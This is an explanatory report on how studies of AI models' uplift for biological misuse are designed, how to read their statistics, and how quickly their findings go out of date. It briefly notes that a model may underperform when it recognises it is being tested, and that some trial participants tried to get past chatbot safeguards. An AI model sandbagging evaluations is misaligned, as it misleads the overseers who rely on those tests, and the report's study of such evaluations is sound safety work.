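# How quickly findings on AI help with biological misuse go out of date

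## What is biological uplift, and why does a finding about it have a date?

Biological uplift is how much better a person performs on biology tasks relevant to misuse with an AI model than with a stated alternative, usually the internet alone. AI developers, government institutes and independent researchers measure it because a model can contain a great deal of biological knowledge without making its users much more capable. A user may ask the wrong question, fail to notice a wrong answer, or already have the same information from a search engine. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs, and policymakers use them when writing rules.

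The results go out of date unusually fast. A drug that doctors tested ten years ago has the same ingredients today, but developers replace their leading AI models within months. A large study with human participants can also take months to plan, run and analyse, as Vaccaro, Song and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026). So a reader who wants to know the current risk often has to rely on an accurate finding about a model that few people still use.

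### The four parts of the comparison

Nobody can say how much uplift "AI" gives until they have settled four things: which model, which people, which task, and compared with what.

In an invented example, researchers give office workers with no training in biology a written plan for growing baker's yeast and two hours to find and correct the mistakes in it. Of the workers who have both a model and the internet, 30% succeed. Of the control group, who have only the internet, 20% succeed, so the model adds 10 percentage points.

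Uplift depends on the users, the task and the help available to the control group, as well as on the model. With a newer model and everything else unchanged, 60% of its users might succeed, a gain of 40 points. If working microbiologists used the original model, the gain might vanish, since nearly all of them would spot the mistakes unaided. If the office workers had to grow the yeast themselves, which is a wet-lab task (hands-on work with biological materials), both groups might do equally badly because nobody in either has handled the equipment before. If the only change were that the control group could telephone a laboratory technician, 45% of that group might succeed, and the model's 10-point gain would become a 15-point deficit.

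Studies differ on all four parts. In the Amazon-led study *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) counted people as biology non-experts if they had passed at least one college course in the life sciences but had not completed a major or minor in them. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited some of their novices from fields such as English and philosophy. The task matters just as much. Gupta and colleagues tested chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear planning and confirmed material uplift only in the radiological part. Model-assisted plans sometimes earned expert-level ratings for the quality of their instructions, but good instructions from a model do not guarantee a gain over what people manage without it.

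Readers most easily overlook the alternative that AI is compared with. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run studies of this kind, and heard that some control groups had only a search engine while others had human experts or other software. "It's always relative to something," one of them said. Even "the internet" needs defining now that search engines show AI summaries. Zhang and colleagues had their control group switch those summaries off.

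A finding about uplift has a date because, of the four parts, only the task stays the same. Developers release new models. People get more practice with them, so the same participants might do better six months later, as another interviewee observed. The alternative also improves as ordinary tools incorporate AI, which can make a trend hard to see. If success in the control group rises from 20% to 45% over two years and success with a model rises from 30% to 55%, the measured uplift is 10 points both times, although far more people can now do the task. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem.

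### Where the evidence comes from

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model and compare the two groups' results. This is the most direct way to measure uplift, but it is slow and costly to repeat because testing each new model requires new participants.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring a model without human participants, and researchers can rerun it quickly. When SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested a pre-release model in April 2026, the model beat every human expert's score on the organisation's static tests. Such a score doesn't show how much the model would help a novice. Benchmark scores can also stop being useful for comparing models. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that researchers no longer learn anything new from many benchmark tasks.

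Expert judgment is a looser category. It covers specialists who grade a model's answers and specialists who try to get harmful help from the model (red-teaming). They can show that a model sometimes gives dangerous help, but they rarely have a control group, so they seldom know how much of that help was available elsewhere.

Developers base their threshold decisions on all of this. A capability threshold is a level of ability that a developer has said in advance will require stronger safeguards, and the developer judges under its own rules whether a model has reached it. Those rules can be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that one developer set its threshold at "material uplift" without defining how much uplift is material. An announcement that a model has reached a threshold is therefore weak evidence about the size of an effect, though it may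 be good evidence of how worried the developer is.

### Reading a result

Suppose 50 of the office workers had the model and 50 did not, and that 15 (30%) succeeded with it and 10 (20%) without it. The difference is 10 percentage points, and the ratio is 30 divided by 20, or 1.5.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the ratio as the main measure because it has no units, so researchers can use it to compare tasks scored in different ways. But a ratio of 2 can describe a rise from 2% to 4% or from 40% to 80%, and the difference matters to anyone worried about how many people can do something dangerous. The ratio of two success rates also has a maximum. If 20% of the control group succeeds, the ratio cannot exceed 5 even when everyone with the model succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues give 5 as an example of the smallest effect of safety concern, but no model could reach it on a task where more than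 20% of the control group succeeds.

When nobody in the control group succeeds, the division has no finite answer. Vaccaro and colleagues propose treating this as a sign that the model has given people an entirely new ability. That would be hasty in a small trial, because even if one person in four could do the task unaided, a control group of ten would produce no successes about 6% of the time.

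Chance affects every such number. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many repeated trials, would capture the true value 95% of the time. For the 100 office workers, it runs from about −7 to +27 percentage points, or from 0.75 to 3.0 as a ratio. The range includes zero difference (a ratio of 1), so this is a null result, which means the researchers found no statistically significant difference. It doesn't show that the model has no effect, because the data are consistent with anything from slightly lowering the success rate to more than doubling it.

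If each group had 500 people and the percentages stayed the same, the estimate of the model's help would not change, but the interval would shrink to between 5 and 15 points, so the result would no longer be null.

A null result is not enough to show that an effect is negligible. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers decide in advance the largest effect they would consider harmless, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. With a limit of 20 points, the trial of 100 people would fail this check and the trial of 1,000 would pass, even though its gain was statistically significant.

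Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence for an effect should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a strict standard for new causal claims, a p-value below 0.005. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model made no difference. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the conventional 0.05 and warn against strict corrections, because they think missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm. A trial of the yeast task with 200 people in each group and the same success rates would have a p-value of about 0.02. That would count as a finding under the 0.05 standard but as suggestive at most under the 0.005 standard, so readers need to know which standard a summary uses when it calls a result "significant".

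In Zhang and colleagues' study, for example, novices worked on demanding computer-based biology tasks, some for up to 13 hours, with either a set of leading models from 2025 or the internet alone. Those with the models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The whole interval is well above 1, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. But the study had only 57 participants, and ten of them alternated between the two conditions in a fixed order instead of being assigned at random. The models on their own often outscored the people using them, which suggests that better elicitation (better prompts, tools and user skill) would have produced a larger effect.

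A ratio can also change when the model stays the same. Vaccaro and colleagues list two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same kind of planning task, both from system cards, the reports Anthropic publishes with its models. The first is 2.1 and statistically significant, while the second, from a later card, is 1.5 and not significant. They list no sample size for either, so a reader cannot tell whether chance, different participants or different conditions explain the gap.

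### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose a large, well-run trial in early 2025 found that a model raised novices' success rate on a laboratory task by at most a few percentage points. People might then say that the model gave those novices little help at the time, that current models give novices little help, or that AI models will give novices little help.

The trial directly supports only the claim about the tested model. *Principles and Guidelines* gives a sentence pattern for keeping a claim within those limits. For the trial of 100 office workers, the claim would be roughly that access to this model, compared with the internet alone, changed the success rate on this task by an estimated 10 points (95% interval −7 to +27) among office workers without biology training during the weeks of the study, and that anything broader needs further evidence. A claim that doesn't fit this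 pattern is usually broader than the study supports.

Applying that result to current models means assuming that newer models are no better at the steps where the participants got stuck, that people have not learned to use models more effectively, and that the alternative to using a model has not changed. Each assumption might hold, but a trial that ended before the newer models came out cannot confirm any of them. The same caution applies to findings of large uplift. The figure of 4.16 is for OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and the other models in that study, and is not an estimate for their successors.

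The claim about future models needs a theory of what will keep limiting people however good the models become. The usual candidate is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in words. If tacit knowledge is the real obstacle and models cannot supply it, a null result from 2025 might hold for a long time. But a trial that compares people with and without one model does not by itself show why participants failed.

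One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that researchers usually measure how well people use a model today, while a safety decision often depends more on how well people will use it after a few years of practice. Even a claim about a single unchanged model can therefore go further than the evidence supports.

### Wrong, or right and expired

When later results differ from an earlier study's, the earlier finding may have been wrong, or it may have expired. A finding is wrong if it was false of the model, people, task and alternative tested at the time. This could happen if members of the control group secretly used a chatbot, the scoring missed what mattered, or the researchers read a null result from a tiny sample as proof of safety. A finding has expired if it was true of what the researchers tested but no longer describes the models that people use.

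Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, similarly distinguishes the age of a model from the "currency" of a claim, meaning how far the evidence still supports that claim after the technology has changed. An old result remains evidence about the system that researchers tested, but it supports a narrower range of conclusions over time. Nobody has yet validated Iacono's framework, but it helps to identify the common error of overgeneralizing from a study that is sound and still current. If one model scored 68% in September 2024, a report that "language models score 68%" was too broad from the day it was written, even though the original result can stay true for good.

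Critics may say that a reassuring finding was flawed from the start or that it has gone out of date. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments relied on inadequate benchmarks and on the assumption that tacit knowledge is a barrier. If they are right, those assessments were already flawed when published, and using the same methods on newer models would lead to more mistakes. Someone who thinks a null result is only out of date can accept the methods and ask for a new trial with current models.

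The cleanest way to tell an outdated finding from a mistaken one is to put the old model and a new one through the same trial. If the old model again gives little help and the new one gives a lot, the original finding was right but has expired. If the old model now gives a lot of help too, either the first study missed something or people have become better at using the model, and only detailed records of how participants worked could show which. Researchers cannot always run this comparison. An interviewee working on a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that the developer had updated the model during planning and that the earlier version was no longer available.

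## How long do the models in a study stay current?

The models in a study are often out of date before the results come out. In five human studies published between January 2024 and February 2026, most of the named models were nine to twelve months old on publication day. In the three latest studies, every main model already had a successor.

The largest of the five studies, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took the dedicated work of four people for more than a year, according to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and had a researcher on the project. The study gave 153 novices a series of wet-lab tasks over eight weeks. About half could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many people completed all the core tasks.

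### Where the time goes

Before the trial began, the team had to design and pilot the tasks, get approval from an ethics board and recruit volunteers. The board also had to approve any later changes to the protocol. On the second day, for example, the team added an easier standard for moving on from the opening test, which involved measuring small volumes of liquid, because so few people had passed it.

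Recruitment is slow because suitable people are scarce. Hong and colleagues needed adults with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience who were free for four hours a day, five days a week, for most of a summer. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people to the Amazon-led study of planning tasks, and over 2,000 registered. Staff vetted the registrations by hand, which left 527 usable participants.

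Grading also takes people. In the wet-lab trial, two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both groups so that the assessors could not tell who had used a model. Gupta and colleagues obtained at least four expert reviews of every plan, more than 2,000 in total.

Someone then has to decide whether the study is safe to publish. For the wet-lab trial, an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the risks and authorised publication. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees in mid-2025, nine were already public, four were under review, and three were unlikely to be published, for commercial or security reasons. Peer reviewers can cause further delay by asking for results on a newer model, which would require a new group of participants.

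How much each stage of a study adds to the models' age depends on when the researchers choose them. Hong and colleagues let participants use whatever models Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered when the trial opened on 26 June 2025, so the long preparation added little to the models' age. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released on 22 May, was then 35 days old. It was 92 days old when the laboratory work ended on 22 August and 272 days old when the preprint appeared on 18 February 2026, so two-thirds of its age at publication came after the laboratory work. Halving the time from the end of that work to the preprint would have saved three months, compared with about four weeks from halving the laboratory phase.

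Developers also kept releasing models during the trial, with four frontier launches by METR's count. Participants got access to two of the new models, GPT-5 for the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. Adding them kept the trial closer to what people outside it were using, but the result therefore reflects a changing set of models and doesn't show how a group with GPT-5 from the first day would have done.

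Developers work to a much shorter timetable. METR puts the gap between the end of training and the planned release at days or a few weeks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. It also argues that testers with three weeks or less usually have no time to design new tests, or even to repeat ones that failed. Even 20 business days is only half of the eight weeks the wet-lab participants spent in the laboratory. Unless developers hold models back for months, the results of such a trial will be about models the public already has.

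Shorter, computer-based trials can be run before a model is released. Gupta and colleagues tested an unreleased model in a six-hour session, and some participants worked for another four hours on a second day. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning trial in which novices used either a pre-launch version of Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3.

The model in such a trial is as new as it can be, but the public may never get the version that participants used. After finding uplift on radiological tasks, Amazon added training data and filters to its model and tested it again. Amazon's paper does not name the model, so outside readers cannot work out its age. Reflection concluded that neither Beam nor Kimi K3 gives novices material uplift, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a small sample with a significant outlier. Comparing two models also cannot show,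 without further evidence, how much either one helps beyond internet access alone.

### How old the models were

Two studies from January 2024 extend the comparison back to the GPT-4 period. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study for the research institute RAND, compared plans that teams wrote with and without a model. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested GPT-4 with biology experts and students. The table also includes *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), a ten-person laboratory pilot. A model's age is the time from its first public release to the study's publication, to the nearest month.

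| Study | Main models tested (release) | Data collection | Publication | Among the best models that day | Age of tested models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Unnamed models available in summer 2023 | 2023 | January 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | About 5 months or more |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023) | By January 2024 | 31 January 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 11 months |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | o1 (December 2024) | No dates given | 15 December 2025 | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 | 12 months |
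| Hong and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025), o3 (April 2025), Claude Opus 4 (May 2025); GPT-5 added in August | 26 June to 22 August 2025 | 18 February 2026 | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 | 9 to 11 months; GPT-5, 6 months |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025), o3 (April 2025), Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Roughly spring to summer 2025 | February 2026 | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 | 9 to 11 months |

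The RAND figure is a minimum because the researchers kept the models anonymous, which has already caused confusion. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a paper on common risk limits for AI developers, includes a table that places RAND's null result in the row for GPT-4o. That result came from the models of 2023, and OpenAI released GPT-4o months after RAND's study came out.

The ages in the last column are also only a starting point, because people keep citing a study after it appears. Claude Opus 4 was nine months old when the wet-lab preprint came out and 18 months old by late November 2026.

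Models also go out of date in studies outside biology. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* describes an Oxford study of AI health advice whose participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. By the time Axios wrote about the study, ChatGPT was using GPT-5.2.

### A pilot that outlived its model

The smallest study used the oldest named model in the table, o1. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab. They randomly assigned five to use ChatGPT running o1 along with the internet, and the other five to use the internet alone. Over three days, each person tried to get common laboratory bacteria to produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Anyone who failed could try a second time, and a specialist helped people who were stuck.

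On the first attempt, three of the five ChatGPT users completed all three days, compared with one of the five people in the control group. After the second attempt, the totals were four ChatGPT users and three people in the control group. Tests confirmed proinsulin in samples from three ChatGPT users and two people in the control group.

These numbers are consistent with uplift but very weak evidence for it. If ChatGPT made no difference, chance would still produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour about 26% of the time. With five people in each group, only a gap of four or more would have been statistically significant at the 0.05 level. Romero-Severson and colleagues say the pilot was too small for that, and that they wanted to learn whether such a study was feasible and how to run one. They also concluded that the task was a poor test for uplift because people without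 ChatGPT could mostly do it, though the specialist's help makes that uncertain.

The team had already changed models once while designing the study. Early volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could take in video and talk to them. Many found it distracting, and its instructions often included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have. Switching to o1 with "deep research", a mode for longer web searches, seemed to solve these problems, but users complained that the answers were so detailed that reading them slowed the work.

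By the time the paper appeared, OpenAI had replaced o1 in ChatGPT with o3 and then released GPT-5. This hardly matters for the success rates, which could not have settled much even when the trial ended. It matters more for the observations of people at work, which were the most informative part of the pilot and depend heavily on the product. A reader in December 2025 could not assume that ChatGPT still gave novices overlong answers, or that it had stopped describing buttons that did not exist.

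### Is age in months the right measure?

A year-old model is not necessarily out of date, because its results still apply to newer models if those are no better at the task studied. GPT-4 was 11 months old when OpenAI published its trial, but an updated version, GPT-4 Turbo, was still among the best public models. By contrast, Anthropic had already released three successors to Claude Opus 4 by the time the wet-lab preprint appeared, when the model was nine months old.

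Limited evidence suggests that successive models can give people much the same help. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through data collection for Zhang and colleagues' study, and they found that its release made no significant difference to the results. But only 11% of participants, or about six people, used it, so the study could easily have missed a real improvement.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that the uplift ratio in Anthropic's own trials was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5 that November. In February 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, and people using it made more critical errors. Over the same nine months, the three models' scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of laboratory troubleshooting questions, rose from about 35% to about 42%. Judging by release dates or benchmark scores, one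 would have expected Opus 4.6 to help more than Opus 4.5.

This is the best case for the objection, though it rests on a few small trials without published confidence intervals. Both the rise and the dip may be noise, and that noise could hide a real improvement. The paper adds that a model may perform below its ability when it recognises that it is being tested.

Age in months can also make a study look more current than it is, because the pace of progress changes. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. On Anthropic's version, the company's models gained about 16 points in the 357 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about 16 more in the 134 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. By this measure, a study of a model less than five months old could be as far behind in spring 2026 as a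 study of a year-old model was in early 2025. The index covers general ability, however, and a 16-point gain might mean a large improvement on one biology task and none on another.

A study's age is a reason to check its result against newer models, especially at the steps where participants got stuck. Some obstacles disappear quickly. At Los Alamos, a single change of ChatGPT version seems to have removed the red button.

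## What did the studies of 2024 find, and what did they rule out?

In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published a trial in which a chatbot made no statistically significant difference to how well people planned or researched a biological attack. Both trials were small, and most participants with a chatbot used one that refused some of their requests. Commentators still soon cited the two together as evidence that earlier warnings had been exaggerated.

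### RAND's red teams

Mouton and colleagues recruited 45 researchers from RAND and the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific and put them in teams of three. Each team played a hostile group, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company, and had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person to write an attack plan.

The main comparison involved 12 teams and four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others also had a chatbot, either LLM A or LLM B, as the report calls them. Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), then discussed them and gave final scores.

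Mouton and colleagues combined the biological and operational scores into a "viability" score using the geometric mean (the square root of their product). A plan that scores 5 on one scale and 1 on the other gets 2.2 rather than the ordinary average of 3, because a plan with bad biology won't work even if its logistics are good.

| Access | Biological feasibility | Operational feasibility | Viability |
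|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4.13 | 3.06 | 3.52 |
| Internet and LLM A | 3.63 | 3.94 | 3.64 |
| Internet and LLM B | 3.13 | 2.81 | 2.96 |

Teams with a model averaged 3.30 for viability, 0.22 points below the control group (p = 0.64). Even the largest gain in the table, 0.88 points for LLM A on operational feasibility, was not statistically significant.

Mouton and colleagues estimate that they could have detected a difference of about one point. Their published scores give a 95% confidence interval of about −1.2 to +0.8 points for the two models together, which excludes a large average benefit but not a modest one. For LLM A alone, with only four teams, the interval is about −1.8 to +2.0 points. A two-point gain would have moved a typical plan from having significant flaws to having modest ones. The wider interval is more relevant because a real attacker could choose the more useful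 model.

Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. Three extra teams, all with a model, worked on the third scenario. Two knew little about biology or chatbots, and their plans ranked last and third from last among all 15. No similar team worked without a model, so the study cannot show how much a model helps novices. The third extra team had long experience with chatbots and got the highest score, 5.24, but mainly by reading academic papers. Its assessment was also easier, because half as many experts scored the plan and they skipped the discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

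The models' safeguards also affected the result. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and one team said they "defaulted to using Google instead". LLM B answered more readily, but its users had to spend time coaxing out answers and checking them. The trial therefore measured how much models with safeguards helped people, and Mouton and colleagues say they did not examine models without them.

They nevertheless concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the abilities of the models available in summer 2023. This claim is stronger than their data support. No plan in any group earned a satisfactory score, and they acknowledged that the participants' lack of expertise or the study's design could have produced a null result whatever the models could do. They were more careful about the future, calling the durability of their finding "an open question" because they had not measured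 how far short the models fell.

### OpenAI's trial and the disputed correction

OpenAI tested 100 people individually. Fifty had doctorates in biology and professional laboratory experience, and 50 were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. Each person had a session of up to five hours to answer five research questions, which covered the stages of an attack from the first idea to release.

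Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers out of ten for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long people took and how difficult they found the tasks.

With GPT-4, the experts' average accuracy score rose by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students, though OpenAI warned that this might only mean that chatbots write down more details than people do. OpenAI found no clear effect on innovation, time or perceived difficulty.

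The experts and students used different versions of GPT-4, so these figures don't show that experts benefit more. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get past its safeguards. By one count, about 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal or technical error, compared with about 1% of the experts'. Neither version could browse the web or use other tools.

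The scoring may also have hidden some of the benefit, because a participant who missed a preliminary step got no credit for the more advanced steps that depended on it. Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that someone who made one early mistake could score about the same as someone who got everything wrong.

The main dispute was about statistics. When researchers make many comparisons, some will look significant by chance. OpenAI guarded against this with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual p-value limit of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, for example, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.005. None of OpenAI's results passed the corrected test, but according to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if the company had tested nothing else.

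Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued that the correction was inappropriate because it is meant for researchers who search through many possible effects without a clear hypothesis. This trial, he wrote, had one obvious question, which was whether a language model makes people more accurate.

Marcus was right that correcting across many separate tasks and measures is a poor way to answer that question. But OpenAI's footnote describes a test the company could have made its main one, and choosing the main test after seeing the results makes a significant finding less convincing.

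Some of Marcus's other evidence is weaker. Experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which Marcus compared to five coin tosses landing the same way, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to include slightly better researchers, it could have led on every one. Marcus also pointed to one task on which four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score, compared with one of the 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur about 17% of the time. Marcus had also picked that task from several, which is the kind of selection that a correction for multiple comparisons is meant to account for.

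OpenAI acknowledged that its trial could detect only very large effects. By a standard calculation, a comparison of two groups of 25 has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about 0.7 standard deviations. After a correction for ten comparisons, the effect would have to be about one standard deviation for the same chance of detection. If individual scores had a standard deviation of two points, the trial could easily have missed a true gain of one point.

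OpenAI wrote that the research version of GPT-4 might improve experts' access to dangerous information, and it did not claim to have shown that the model was harmless. Like Vaccaro and colleagues, it treated a missed danger as worse than a false alarm. It also said that nobody had established how large an increase would be dangerous, so there was no agreed limit for an equivalence test.

In July 2024, Meta also reported no significant uplift. In the trial described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), pairs of participants spent six hours planning a fictitious biological or chemical attack, some using only the internet and others using Llama 3 as well. Unlike the model in OpenAI's study, Llama 3 could search the web and run code. Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning graded the plans.

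### The sceptics' case

By the end of 2024, sceptics had a better argument than the trials' null results. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the published evidence in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and argued that it did not support the level of popular alarm.

In 2023, Soice and colleagues warned that chatbots would make pandemic agents widely accessible, after students with no scientific training used the chatbots to plan an attack. Their study had no control group, but Peppin and colleagues found three others that compared a model with the internet. RAND and OpenAI reported no significant uplift, and Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without giving enough detail for outsiders to judge it.

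Peppin and colleagues then argued that even a real gain in information might barely raise the chance of an attack, because an attacker must also obtain materials and equipment, make the agent in a laboratory and release it successfully. They knew of no experiment that linked better information from a chatbot to success at those later stages. Anyone who inferred a serious danger from a better written plan was therefore assuming that link, which was the most important step in the argument.

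The other studies partly support this. OpenAI found that detailed instructions and troubleshooting advice were already easy to get online, yet biological terrorism remained rare, which suggests that something other than information holds attackers back. Mouton and colleagues counted only 36 biological attacks among the roughly 210,000 terrorist attacks that one database listed for the previous 50 years.

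The sceptics' argument is a stronger reason to think the absolute risk is small than to think the relative increase is small. Suppose that 10% of would-be attackers could produce a workable plan and 1% of those could carry it out, so that one in 1,000 would succeed. If a model doubled the share who could plan but didn't change the share of planners who could carry out the attack, two in 1,000 would succeed. That rate is still low, but it is twice as high, which might matter for an attack that could kill a great many people. The sceptics' case is much stronger if the people whom models help to plan would fail in the laboratory anyway.

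It also depends on models being unable to help with laboratory work, which neither January trial tested. Peppin and colleagues recognised this gap and cited OpenAI's assessment that its o1 model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat but could not replace hands-on skills.

There are two reasons to give the review's evidence less weight than its authors did. Gryphon Scientific had worked on all three studies that included an internet comparison, so those studies were less independent of one another than they might seem. The review was also about "current" models, but the newest model in those studies was Claude 3, which Anthropic had released nine months before the review came out.

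Critics replied that such studies were weak evidence about later models. Marcus wrote that even if GPT-4 could not help an expert make something truly dangerous, that was no evidence about GPT-5. Mouton made the same point about RAND's result in comments that DailyAI quoted. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a 2026 essay, contrasts the review's conclusion with the warnings OpenAI and Anthropic issued within six months of it. In 2025, RAND itself published Brent and McKelvey's argument that then-current models did increase the risk.

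The reply is a good answer to anyone who used the 2024 results to dismiss later models, but Peppin and colleagues wrote that their findings offered no conclusions about future models and that it would be "irresponsible" to dismiss the risk. A more capable model also does not, by itself, answer their argument about laboratory work. In Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, researchers who reviewed later evaluations still thought the tests failed to measure important physical obstacles, and that answering the sceptics would probably take trials in which people did the physical work.

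### How "this generation" became "AI"

Mouton and colleagues tested the models of summer 2023. Their trial was small, and it failed to detect a difference, which doesn't show that there was none. Other writers soon left out one or both of these qualifications.

RAND publicized its findings in a newsletter item on 25 January 2024, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?*, which described existing models as "not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack". This limits the claim to existing models, but it treats a lack of evidence that they helped as evidence that they could not.

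The first qualification, that the findings applied to current models, disappeared within months. *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats*, published in April 2024 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, quotes RAND's conclusion about the "current generation" of models. But it says in its own words that experts had found that language models in general do not significantly enhance anyone's ability to carry out a biological attack, and it uses this to argue against premature regulation. The evidence did support the narrower point that some 2023 warnings had gone beyond what anyone had shown. But regulations usually outlast a generation of models, so the case against them also needed evidence about later models.

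Even Walsh, who objected that RAND had tested only planning and had claimed too much, left out the qualifier "current generation" when quoting what appears to be the same sentence.

OpenAI's result also became simpler in retelling. The company had reported "at most a mild uplift" and called the evidence inconclusive. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described GPT-4 as "no more risky than online search", although it also described the model as barely more helpful than the web. "Barely more" fits the small average gain fairly well, but the trial was too small to support "no more".

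Repeating an old finding about "current" models can mislead readers even if the word "current" is kept, because its meaning changes with the date of the text. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (October 2025) says that OpenAI and Anthropic had found at most a marginal increase in risk from "current generation models". The companies said something similar in early 2024, but by October 2025 both had issued more serious warnings about newer models.

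Formal publication can make old evidence look new in the same way. When Peppin and colleagues presented their review at a conference in June 2025, they updated some of the policy background but still relied on the same studies to say that "current" models posed no immediate risk. Later authors could then cite the review as a 2025 paper. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (May 2026) does so, and describes the review's separate conclusion about specialised biological tools, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins, as being about "contemporary" tools. The review had first appeared in December 2024.

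## Why did judgments change in 2025?

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released a model with extra safeguards because it might help people make biological or similar weapons. The companies said, in different words, that they were no longer confident these models were below the relevant capability threshold, but none announced that a model had crossed it.

### What the developers said

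The change began with forecasts. In January, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concluded that rapid gains on benchmarks made it "increasingly hard to rule out large-scale risks in near-future models". On 25 February, OpenAI's system card for deep research, a product that searches the web and writes long reports, rated the biological risk "medium", meaning that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. But OpenAI added that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" reproduce such threats, and it expected them to cross the "high" threshold soon.

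OpenAI repeated the warning in April for o3 and o4-mini, which it judged to be below the threshold. That month it also revised its rules for classifying models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still said that the company's most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not "yet capable enough to pose severe risks".

Anthropic was the first to go beyond a forecast. On 22 May it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections that includes filters on weapons-related conversations and tighter security against theft of the model. These protections are for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections, but wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025)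 that "we could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard". That was enough under the rule in Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, which applies the higher standard unless the company has determined that a model is "sufficiently far below" the threshold.

On 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. The company "decided to treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025), although it did "not have definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice" to cause severe biological harm, its threshold for that rating. Three weeks later, OpenAI used almost the same words about the reasoning version of GPT-5.

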